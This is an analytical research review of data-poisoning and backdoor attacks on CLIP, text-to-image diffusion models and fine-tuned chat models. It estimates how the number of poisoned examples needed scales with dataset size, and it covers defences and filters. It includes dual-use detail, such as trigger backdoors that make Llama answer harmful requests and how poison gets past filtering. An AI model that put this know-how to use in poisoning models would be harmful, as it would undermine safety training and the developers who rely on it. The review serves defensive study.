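Poisoning 3 images in a dataset of 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, but poisoning 15 in 15 million succeeded only half as often. The success rate should have risen if only the number of poisoned images mattered, and stayed the same if only their proportion did. Taken at face value, the two figures imply an elasticity above 1. The remark may hold for the rest of the curve, which extends to 512 poisoned images, but it does not fit this example.

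The two figures are imprecise. If each comes from 32 models, 40% is about 13 successes and 20% is about 6. A gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten if both attacks had the same true success rate. Chance is less likely to explain the gap if the count rule is true, because the rule predicts a higher rate for the 15 images, not an equal one.

The datasets differ in more than size. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in captions in equal samples of a million pairs from each collection. They then measured how often a triggered caption retrieved images of the attacker's chosen class. In Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough for the class to appear among the top five results more than 80% of the time. In YFCC, reaching that rate took 75 pairs with a one-word trigger and 250 with a sentence trigger. They attribute the difference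 to noisier data in YFCC.

That could explain the weak YFCC result if it also applied to targeted poisoning, but Yao and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two datasets for targeted attacks. Their attack succeeded on 23 of 24 photographs in one dataset and 22 of 24 in the other, and an older method did slightly better on YFCC. In both datasets, the attack reached full strength at about 35 poisoned captions per photograph. This comparison used much higher doses than 3 or 15, so noise could still matter at low doses.

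Competing clean data may not explain the anomaly. A dataset five times as large should contain more accurately captioned photographs like the target, but Carlini and Terzis took all their target photographs from the validation part of Conceptual Captions, so similar pictures may well be more common in the smaller dataset. A difference in classifier is also an unlikely cause. The 40% figure is for zero-shot classification and the paper does not say which classifier the 20% refers to, but the two classifiers agreed in targeted poisoning. The anomaly remains unexplained, which is a reason not to extend the flat backdoor result to targeted attacks.

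### Later doses and later size tests

Later work on poisoned CLIP models, most of it about defences, shows how much the threshold depends on the details of training. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) also trained on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and used a patch of the same size, placed at random. The attack worked on 95.3% of test pictures with 75 poisoned images, 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. In the earlier study, 75 images with randomly placed patches had almost no effect, and 300 with the patch in a fixed corner worked about half the time.

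Bansal and colleagues made 64 passes over the data instead of 30 and used batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024. Only about one batch in 310 contained a poisoned image, so the weakening that Carlini and Terzis saw at 0.04 poisoned images per batch is not a general limit. The captions may matter more. The earlier backdoor runs used ordinary captions from the dataset that mentioned the label, while Bansal and colleagues used phrases like "a photo of a banana", which is the kind the zero-shot test uses.

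An experiment that kept the original 30 passes and batch size supports this explanation. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, could download only 2.3 million of the pairs because many links had expired. They poisoned 0.01% of them, about 230 images, with captions built from such a template, and the patch worked on 100% of test pictures. But they also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, which is another possible cause.

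Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect of dataset size, using 1,500 poisoned images in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs. The attack success rates were 99.7%, 98.9% and 99.9%, respectively. These results can't establish whether the required count is constant or proportional to the data, because 1,500 images would be enough at all three sizes in either case. In their other runs, 75 images were nearly enough for the largest dataset, and this test used 20 times that number.

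Weaker evidence suggests that the required count grows more slowly than the dataset. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) put 150 patched images into a million pairs, and the backdoor worked 78% of the time. In smaller runs, they put 90 into 100,000 pairs, six times the poison rate, and it worked only about 40% of the time. But the batch size and number of passes also changed, and a model trained on 100,000 pairs learns much less about images in general. Yang and colleagues also assume the opposite trend, saying that their million pairs are easier to poison than the full 3 million.

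Experiments that hold the poisoning rate fixed while the dataset grows can also give evidence about elasticity, unless the attack already succeeds every time. At a fixed rate, the number of poisoned examples rises in proportion to the data. If the number required rose just as fast, the success rate would stay level, and if it rose more slowly, the success rate would improve. Huang and colleagues used the same rates in Conceptual Captions and in Conceptual 12M, a related collection of up to 12 million pairs. All their triggers except the patch alter the whole picture. The table shows the success rates in percent.

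| Trigger | Poison rate | 2.3 million pairs | Conceptual 12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 0.01% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Patch, true caption | 0.07% | 95.0 | 91.5 |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7 | 99.3 |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8 | 92.3 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 75.9 | 96.0 |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3 | 61.7 |

The first row is uninformative because the patch had already reached 100%. Of the other five triggers, three were clearly more effective in the larger collection and two were slightly less effective. Overall, this suggests an elasticity below 1, though the collections differ in content and the models trained on the larger one were generally more accurate.

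Yao and colleagues also varied the dataset size within each of their two collections while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. Success climbed quickly once there were enough poisoned captions, then levelled off. They take this as evidence that the number of poisoned captions drives the attack, and it does count against a constant rate. But it doesn't specifically support a constant count, because any elasticity below 1 would produce a rise. Smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, which could by itself have lowered success.

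None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on more than 15 million pairs, while the original CLIP learned from 400 million. If the number of poisoned images needed stays constant as the dataset grows, 300 patched images would be enough for 400 million pairs, but if the rate stays constant at 0.01%, an attacker would need 40,000. The 300 images would be fewer than one in a million pairs, compared with one in 40,000 in the sparsest successful run described here, Bansal and colleagues' 75 images in 3 million.

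Bansal and colleagues poisoned the original model, trained on 400 million pairs, by fine-tuning it on another 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which had the patch. The backdoor then worked 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a model trained from scratch with the same number of poisoned pairs in a dataset of the same size. The earlier clean training gave little protection, much as in the Pythia runs that began from different checkpoints. However, all the poison was in the last 500,000 pairs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the same 1,500 images were scattered through 400 million pairs.

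### What clean training removes

Further training on clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss barely affects these backdoors, presumably because no clean pair contradicts what the model learned about the patch. Bansal and colleagues took models poisoned with 1,500 images and fine-tuned them for 10 passes on 100,000 clean pairs. The patch still worked 99.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. The success rate of a backdoor whose poisoned images kept their true captions fell further, from 83.6% to 70.1%.

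The proposed defence, CleanCLIP, changes the objective by adding a loss that pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy. This trains the two encoders partly independently and weakens the link between the patch and the word. With the same 100,000 pairs, the patch's success rate fell sharply, to 10.5%, while zero-shot accuracy on clean images dropped only from 19.1% to 18.1%. Fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled ImageNet pictures removed the backdoor entirely, even with 5,000 pictures, but the result is an ordinary classifier for those labels.

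CleanCLIP was less effective at removing the backdoor when the original dataset was smaller. With 1,500 poisoned images, the patch worked about 99% of the time before cleaning, whether the dataset had 500,000, 1.5 million or 3 million pairs. After cleaning, it still worked 24.7%, 10.9% and 7.7% of the time, respectively. When the dataset stayed at 3 million pairs and the number of poisoned images fell from 1,500 to 300 and then 75, the success rate after cleaning fell from 7.7% to 3.7% and then 2.4%. Success after cleaning therefore rose with the number of poisoned images and fell with the size of the dataset, as it would if it depended on the poisoning rate. A stronger setting of the defence cut the 24.7% to 14%, still nearly twice the figure for the largest dataset. The exact numbers are uncertain because each condition had only one model, but an attacker who needs the backdoor to survive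 this kind of cleaning may have to add more poisoned images as the dataset grows.

Defences can also act during the original training. In every third pass, Yang and colleagues matched each image to the most similar caption in a changing pool instead of its own caption. With 50 poisoned pairs per photograph in the million-pair dataset, this cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.8% to 12.5%. When Huang and colleagues tried the method against about 230 poisoned pairs for one photograph, the attack still succeeded every time. In Yang and colleagues' 100,000-pair runs, random cropping, colour changes and small caption edits alone cut the patch's success rate from 42.3% to 0.3%. Such alterations are common in image training, so a dose measured without them may be too low to work on a model trained with them.

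### Finding the poison in the data

A lower poison rate makes one kind of detection easier. Huang and colleagues first train a model on the suspect data and then check how isolated each image's vector is within a random group of 2,048 pairs. Patched images cluster together, far from everything else. At a rate of 0.01%, a group seldom contains more than one patched image, so that image stands out because its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. At 10%, a group contains about 200, and each has plenty of close neighbours. One of their scores ranks a poisoned image above a clean one 99.9% of the time at the lower rate but only 63% of the time at the higher rate, unless the score takes more neighbours into account. If an attacker kept the number of poisoned images constant as the dataset grew, those images would stand out more by this measure.

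The check took about 15 minutes for the 2.3 million pairs on four A100 processors, not counting the time to train the model. When the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained again from scratch, the patch's success rate fell from 100% to 0% and accuracy on clean images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. An attack that needs few examples might still succeed if the filter misses a small share of them. A filter that catches 95% of 230 poisoned pairs leaves about 12, and Carlini and Terzis needed only three for a 40% chance of success against one photograph. In this test, however, removing 10% of the data also stopped the targeted attack.

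The same check found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, about 0.03% of the data, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used an optimization method to recover a cake-like trigger from their own model, and adding it to ImageNet pictures made the model match them to the cake caption 92.4% of the time. A trigger recovered from a publicly released model trained on Conceptual 12M worked 98.9% of the time. To test whether the method could build a working trigger for any caption, they also tried it twice with "a photo of great white shark", and those triggers worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

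## Text-to-image diffusion models and the clean images a poison must outweigh

Clean data does little to weaken the patch backdoors in CLIP, because ordinary pictures do not contain the patch. But if an attacker wants an image generator to draw cats for the word "dog", every correctly captioned picture of a dog in the training set counteracts the poison. In *Nightshade*, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of the same subject. If that holds as datasets grow, this attack needs a roughly constant poison rate rather than a constant count.

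### How rare an ordinary word is

The attack is feasible because most concepts appear in only a small fraction of the training data, a property called concept sparsity. Shan and colleagues measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned web images. Over 92% of the concepts they looked at each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images.

They measured frequency in two ways. Word frequency is the share of captions that contain the word itself. Semantic frequency also includes captions with related words, which are words that the text encoder (the part of a generator that turns a prompt into vectors) maps to similar vectors.

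| Word | Word frequency | Semantic frequency |
|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% (about 1 million images) | 3.28% (about 20 million) |
| neon | 0.024% (about 144,000) | 0.93% (about 5.6 million) |
| alien | 0.0087% (about 52,000) | 0.012% (about 72,000) |

The difference between word frequency and semantic frequency matters for how many poisoned images are needed, because a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches the model something about dogs. The two measures are close for "alien", but for "neon" the semantic frequency is almost 40 times the word frequency. Counting only the captions that contain the word could badly understate the amount of competing clean data.

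### Mislabelled images

The simplest poison is a mislabelled image, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog. Shan and colleagues added such images to a set of 1 million captioned pictures and trained a diffusion model on it from scratch. The set had 2,260 clean images per concept on average. According to a CLIP classifier, 77% of the generated pictures showed the wrong subject with 500 mislabelled images, and 92% did with 1,000.

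Those doses are only 0.05% and 0.1% of the dataset, but they equal 22% and 44% of the clean images of an average concept. So the poison had to be a sizeable fraction of the clean images, but it did not have to outnumber them.

The researchers also trained three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) further on 100,000 new images. Corrupting a concept took about 750 to 1,000 mislabelled images, about the same number as for the model trained from scratch. Yet the pretrained models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, more than 400 times as many as the model trained from scratch.

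All the poison was in the last 100,000 images, where a concept with a 0.1% share, such as "dog", would have only about 100 clean images. The mislabelled images outnumbered those by up to ten to one. The apparently constant count across a 400-fold difference in clean data therefore shows that a large stock of earlier clean images gives limited protection against poison that arrives later. Bansal and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned the original CLIP. The comparison doesn't show how many poisoned images an attacker would need if the poison were scattered through the 600 million.

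### Why one poisoned image can offset fifty clean ones

Shan and colleagues then optimized the poisoned images, which cut the number needed to about 100. Fifty were probably enough to turn "car" into "cow" in SDXL.

Their explanation is that clean images of a subject vary widely in caption, composition and visual features, so each one changes the model's weights in a slightly different direction and the changes partly cancel out. The optimized images all change the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up.

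To test how much clean data protects a concept, the researchers varied the number of clean images of it and recorded how many optimized poisons they needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose linearly with the number of clean images and averaged about 2% of it, so one poisoned image offset roughly 50 clean ones. The from-scratch dataset has 2,260 clean images per concept, and 2% of that is about 45 poisons, the same order of magnitude as the 100 or so that the attack generally needs.

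A linear increase also suggests that the effects of the clean images do not cancel out completely, and that each additional clean image adds about the same amount of resistance. If their effects pointed in random directions, the combined effect of C clean images would grow only with the square root of C, and so would the number of poisons needed to overcome it.

### From a share of the concept to a share of the dataset

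Write s for the share of the dataset that shows a given concept. The number of clean images of it is then about sD, and the 2% rule becomes

N ≈ 0.02 × s × D

If s stays the same as the dataset grows, N grows in proportion to D (an elasticity of 1), and the poison rate stays at 0.02 × s. For "dog", which accounts for 0.1% of the images, the rate is 0.002%, so an attacker would need 20 optimized poisons in a set of 1 million images and 12,000 in a set of 600 million. For "alien", which is much rarer, an attacker would need about 1,000 in the larger set.

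Concept sparsity therefore explains why few poisoned images are enough, but gives no reason for that number to stay fixed as the dataset grows. Shan and colleagues varied the clean images of the concept, so applying their rule to the whole dataset assumes that unrelated images make no difference. It also assumes that the concept's share of the dataset stays constant. That is reasonable for dogs, but the name of a new product may appear in almost no clean captions however large the dataset becomes. The poison would then have almost no clean data to compete with, and the attacker's task would be closer to teaching the model a new subject with ordinary images.

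The 2 percent rule also fails for continued training, whether it is applied to the pretraining images or only to the new ones. Two percent of the 986,000 pretraining images per concept is about 19,700, but about 100 optimized poisons were enough. Two percent of the roughly 100 clean dog images in the new data is 2, which is far too few poisons to work. Evidently, what a model learned in pretraining makes it harder to poison than the new clean images alone would, but each pretraining image adds much less resistance than a new one.

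When a model was trained from scratch, mislabelled images equal to 44% of the clean ones were enough for the attack to succeed 92% of the time, but in continued training they had to outnumber the new clean images several times over. A rule for continued training would need separate terms for the old and new clean images, and these experiments do not provide the term for the old ones.

### A fixed dose in a growing dataset

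Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the constant count in a diffusion model in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reproduce a copyrighted picture when given a specific prompt. Each poisoned image contained one element of the picture and had an accurate caption, and the trigger was a prompt that mentioned all the elements. A generated image counted as a success if a copy-detection model scored its similarity to the original above 0.5. They repeated the attack on 20 pictures and generated 100 images for each.

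One series kept the number of poisoned images at an average of 118 and increased the clean data from 5,000 to 60,000 images. Another kept 10,000 clean images and reduced the number of poisoned images. The table combines the two series and sorts the results by poison rate.

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
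| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The success rate falls steadily as the poison rate falls, whatever the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded more often with 59 poisoned images among 10,000 clean ones than with 118 among 30,000, where the success rate was 4.62%. Based on interpolation between the rows for 10,000 clean images, about 43 poisoned images would have achieved the same success rate in a set of that size. The number of poisoned images needed therefore has an elasticity of ln(118/43) / ln(3), or about 0.9, with respect to the number of clean images.

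Carlini and Terzis found a flat result for 300 patched images, but this backdoor did not produce one, even though it also uses a trigger. One likely reason is that its trigger consists of ordinary phrases. Clean captions use similar phrases for things that look different, and a larger dataset has more such captions.

The length of training could also matter. If each model trained for the same number of steps, a model with a larger dataset would see each poisoned example fewer times, and the success rate would fall even without competing clean data. If each model made the same number of passes through its dataset, competition from clean data would be the more likely cause of the drop.

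The numbers are comparable only within these two series. In a separate experiment with 3,000 clean images from another collection, a poison rate of 5%, or about 158 poisoned images, gave a success rate of 17.14%. This is lower than the success rate in the first row of the table, even though the dose was larger and the dataset smaller.

Wang and colleagues also attacked five versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.1 to 1.5, at a poison rate of 10%. Success on the same kind of picture rose from 18.14% with version 1.1 to 47.61% with version 1.4, then fell to 45.47% with version 1.5. The later versions had trained longer on clean images from LAION, so more clean pretraining was associated with greater vulnerability. The researchers attribute this to the later versions being better at combining several elements in one picture, which the attack requires. The results are further evidence that clean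 pretraining images do not counteract a later poison in proportion to their number.

These results do not fit the claim that poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than their rate. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats in generative AI, presents this claim as a key finding, but the evidence it gives is the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which involved only language models.

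The same survey cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is 40,000 images, well above the 12,000 optimized poisons that the 2% rule implies for "dog" in 600 million images, so a constant rate may offer less protection than it seems to.

### Newer models and smaller datasets

*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) provides another check, though four of its six authors also worked on *Nightshade*. The researchers altered images so that an automatic captioning program would describe the wrong subject, and compared these with plain mislabelled images. In their main experiments, they poisoned 25 concepts at once and used a CLIP classifier to count the generated pictures that did not show the requested subject.

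In their fine-tuning runs, the dataset had 12,500 images, including 125 poisoned ones for each of the 25 concepts. Plain mislabelled images had a success rate of 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 93% on SDXL. Shan and colleagues had needed about 750 to 1,000 mislabelled images for a roughly comparable effect on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, with 100,000 clean images. They used eight times as much data and six to eight times as much poison, an elasticity of about 0.9 to 1.

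That estimate is crude. Wu and colleagues tested only one dose of plain mislabelled images, so fewer might have been enough. The 25 attacks together made up a quarter of the training data and may have reinforced one another. Differences in the number of passes could also have affected the result.

The results from models trained from scratch are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues trained a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on about 500,000 images, with 500 altered ones per concept, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. In the million-image dataset used by Shan and colleagues, the success rate was 77% with 500 mislabelled images and 92% with 1,000. The success rates are closer at the same poison rate (about 0.1%) than at the same number of poisoned images. However, Wu and colleagues' result comes from one model at one dose, and altered images are somewhat more potent than plain ones. In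 Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the same captioning program and image collection as the run from scratch, altered images succeeded 92% of the time and plain ones 88%. Wu and colleagues suspect that altered images produce larger errors during training and so change the weights more.

They also varied the number of altered images per concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The success rate was 9% with none, 58% with 25, 82% with 50, 87% with 75, 89% with 100 and 95% with 125. Most of the effect comes from the first 50 images, so an attacker loses little if a filter catches some of the rest.

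The newest model tested was FLUX, which removes noise with a transformer instead of the U-Net, a convolutional network, used in the Stable Diffusion models. It was no harder to poison than those models. With 125 images per concept, the attack succeeded 99% of the time using altered images and 100% using plain mislabelled ones. Because both rates are near the maximum, a much smaller dose might also have worked, and the experiment cannot show whether FLUX needs fewer images than the older models.

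### Backdoors described by their rate

Most other work on backdoors in diffusion models gives the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of a fine-tuning set. *Parasite* (2025) reports a high success rate when 5% of the data is poisoned, and a marked loss of image quality at 45%. *BadBlocks* (2025) reports that a backdoor still works when the poison rate is below 10%. Neither figure helps much in judging whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples.

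How easily a model learns a backdoor also depends on what the backdoor has to produce. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes backdoors that insert a fixed pattern of pixels, replace one object with another, or change the image's style. The highest success rates were 98.8% for the pixel pattern, 73% for object replacement and 75.7% for style. The pixel backdoor took 2,000 training steps, while the other two took 8,000 each. The researchers conclude that diffusion models learn pixel patterns faster than meanings. The number of poisoned examples needed to insert a pixel pattern is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to replace an object.

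The attacks that use the fewest poisoned images target personalization, in which a user teaches a generator a new object from a few photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) used sets of six images and replaced between one and six of them with pictures of a different object. The number of replacements strongly affected the attack's success, but each replacement also removed a correct image that would have counteracted the poison.

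*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons fine-tuning data to make SDXL add a company logo to pictures without any trigger. The main experiments poisoned 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. Much lower rates worked when the researchers added a trigger phrase to the captions or put the logo only on backpacks. Both changes reduce the number of clean images that contradict the poison. For example, when the logo is meant only for backpacks, clean pictures of other objects no longer contradict it.

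Few tests of diffusion models increase the clean data while keeping the poison fixed, and the longest series here stops at 60,000 images. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), most poisoning attacks on text-to-image models target supervised fine-tuning or earlier stages, and attacks with false captions are mostly limited to fine-tuning. This is understandable because training from scratch is slow. The single Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch took about 10 days on one A100 processor, with a dataset less than a thousandth the size of LAION-Aesthetic.

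### Effects beyond the poisoned word

Poisoning one word also affects related words. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", the model also drew the wrong animal for words such as "puppy" and "husky", and the effect weakened as the words became less similar. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) found the same pattern in a separate attack, where the damage spread more between prompts for which an unpoisoned model draws similar pictures.

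Training images for one word also affect related words. Clean pictures of puppies help protect "dog" from poisoning, which is why semantic frequency matters, and poisoned pictures of dogs damage "puppy". An attacker who wants to corrupt a whole family of words may therefore need fewer images than the total needed to poison each word separately.

Poisoning many unrelated concepts at once can make a text-to-image model fail on prompts that nobody targeted. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this collapse as a failure to match words with pictures. As conflicting image-text pairs accumulate in the training set, the matching becomes harder to learn, and eventually the model produces incoherent images for meaningful prompts. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats the same collapse as an obstacle to planting many backdoors in one model.

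General damage of this kind depends on the total dose across all concepts. This damage also complicates the main results of Wu and colleagues, which come from models with 25 poisoned concepts. They count any picture that does not show the requested subject as a success, so damage from the other 24 attacks could have raised each attack's success rate.

### Persistence

Prompt-specific poisoning can survive substantial further training on clean images. Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. If 0.1% of those images showed dogs, the model would have seen about 200 correctly captioned dogs, twice the number of optimized poisons needed for an attack. Clean data that directly contradict the poison may therefore take a long time to undo it, even though the same data would have made the attack harder if they had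 been present from the start.

Other backdoors seem less durable. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) reports that the pixel, object and style backdoors gradually fade during further training. Durability probably depends on how firmly the model first learned the association as well as how often clean data contradicts it. If only contradiction mattered, one would expect the opposite pattern of durability, because clean captions mention dogs more often than they contain an attacker's trigger.

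### From published images to the delivered dose

The doses given so far include only poisoned images that reach training intact, but a developer's data pipeline can remove some poisoned images before training and make others harmless.

Recaptioning has the largest effect on plain mislabelled images. Early generators trained on the captions that accompanied images on the web. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known text-to-image models and found that every documented one since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 had used an automatic captioning program. If a picture of a cat is captioned "dog", such a program replaces the caption with one about a cat, which turns the poison into a clean example. Almost no mislabelled examples then reach training, however many images the attacker publishes. The 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images in *Nightshade* therefore reflect how diffusion models learn and don't indicate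 how many an attacker would need against a current pipeline.

Recaptioning does not stop the optimized images from *Nightshade*, because a poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and gets an accurate caption. But Wu and colleagues point out that computing these images requires knowing how the target model represents images, and that images made for one model are likely to have little effect on another. A set of 100 images that is enough to poison one generator could therefore be far too few for another.

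Some of the images that Wu and colleagues altered to mislead the captioning program failed to do so. On average, the program described the wrong subject for 72% of them in one collection and 91% in the other, so an attacker would have to publish about 174 or 137 altered images, respectively, to deliver 125 mislabelled ones.

The next obstacle is filtering. Wu and colleagues set each filter so that it also discarded 5% of the clean images, and measured how much of the poison it removed:

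- a filter for image quality removed 6%
- a filter for caption quality removed 1%
- a filter for images on which the diffusion model makes large errors removed 45%
- a filter for poor agreement between image and caption removed 100%

Removing 45% of 125 poisoned images leaves about 69. Judging by the dose curve for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack would still succeed about 85% of the time, only about 10 percentage points less often than with all 125. The agreement filter was completely effective against an attacker who had not prepared for it, but it removed 6% of the images when the researchers designed them with that filter in mind.

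Cleaning every image before captioning it was more reliable but took much more computing time. Wu and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove small alterations, which cut the share of misleading captions to 1.7% even for images designed to get past the other defences. Processing 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics processor. The captions also became less accurate, and the usual threshold for agreement between image and caption would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset.

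In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a tool to remove the alterations from optimized images like those in *Nightshade*. The *Nightshade* software is public so that artists can protect their work from unauthorized training, and the researchers used it to generate as many examples as they needed. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed trains a network to reconstruct the alteration in an image and then subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of the *Nightshade* images and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

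At that detection rate, if the tool missed images at random and fully cleaned the rest, an attacker would have to publish about 500,000 images to deliver 100. Most attackers would be unable to deliver even a dose that did not grow with the dataset. The figure applies to alterations the tool has learned to recognize, and a new method might get more images through until someone retrains the tool. Removing the alterations may not always require a specialized tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat a range of protective alterations.

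## Fine-tuning experiments on chat and code-completion models

In diffusion models, an attack needs more poisoned images when the training set has more clean images of the same subject. Fine-tuned language models can help show whether this is due to the kind of model or to the competing clean data, because an attacker can tie the bad behaviour either to an invented phrase that no clean example contains or to a line of code that many programmers write. Fine-tuning also takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the clean data widely without changing the model.

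### A hundred times as much clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests followed by a three-word trigger. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer. The other examples were harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and harmless instructions, answered normally. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers trained the model for one pass over the data in batches of 32 and ran each condition five times.

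The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. For a given number, increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly changed the success rate. The models still refused most harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

However, the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the dataset grew only by adding harmless instructions, which don't contradict the backdoor. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data barely weakens the backdoor. A developer who enlarges a safety dataset would probably add refusals too, and the experiment didn't test the effect of extra refusals.

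The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, although this model needed more of them than Llama. They also tested the English-to-German switch on GPT-3.5, using English questions with English answers as the clean data. These clean examples have the same task as the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, so the amount of closely related clean data did grow in this experiment.

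The experiments used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed therefore differs by a factor of at most 1.8 between the smallest and largest datasets, so its elasticity with respect to dataset size is between about −0.13 and 0.13. If the attack required a constant fraction of the dataset, an attacker who needed 50 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset would need 5,000 in the largest. The cost of the largest runs limited the researchers to one or two per condition, but random variation could hardly hide a hundredfold increase.

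The extra clean data didn't make the German backdoor noticeably stronger either, although it had done so with Clarke and colleagues' number lists. Perhaps the smallest dataset already supplied enough contrast, since it had at least ten clean examples for every poisoned one at these doses.

The German runs also used a batch size of one, so each poisoned example produced its own update to the model regardless of dataset size. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same across dataset sizes, as it should if the number of poisoned updates determines success, which Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest.

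### What the fitted equations imply

Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their results with symbolic regression, a method in which a program searches for a formula as well as for the numbers in it. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, b is the poison count and n is the total number of examples. Without poison, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, or practically zero. As b grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%. Solving for the poison count gives

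b = ln( ln n / ln(0.86/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.86)

An 80% success rate then takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The elasticity of the number of poisoned examples with respect to n is ln(33.6/30.2) / ln(100), or about 0.02. A 50% success rate takes about 17 examples at the smaller n and about 20 at the larger, again an increase of between three and four.

The number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, n, because it depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Squaring n adds fewer than five poisoned examples. If the equation held that far, an attacker who needed 34 poisoned examples among 100,000 would need about 38 among 10 billion.

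Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the exact form of these equations. Many functions behave similarly over the range the researchers tested, and small changes to the data or to the mathematical operations the program may use can produce a different formula. The equation summarizes datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples reasonably well but is poor evidence about datasets of 10 billion.

The GPT-3.5 equation also disagrees with the results in the paper's text. It is

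ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

and gives 32 poisoned examples for 80% success at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 the researchers report. Rounding may explain this. The paper prints the base as 0.9, which could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95. With 0.95, the equation would give about 65 and 76. The elasticity is about 0.03 with any of these bases, because the base changes both counts by the same factor. The equation is thus more useful for estimating how the dose scales than for estimating the dose itself.

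### Training settings that change the count

The learning rate can affect the number of poisoned examples needed more than a hundredfold increase in clean data does. For the German backdoor with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 16. The number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. Poisoning Llama also took more examples at lower learning rates.

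OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the researchers could not determine why GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They mention the learning rate, the fine-tuning method and the size of the model as possible reasons. The number of poisoned examples needed in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of the number needed for another model trained with unknown settings.

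The order of the data also mattered. In the main Llama runs, the researchers spread the poisoned examples randomly through the dataset. They also tried putting all of them, along with the matching refusals, at the beginning or at the end. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the harmless examples that followed gradually weakened the backdoor. After about 100,000 of them, the attack's success rate was close to zero.

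About 34 poisoned examples still succeeded when spread through a dataset of the same size. They were about 3,000 examples apart on average, so the model trained on another long before the effect of the last had disappeared.

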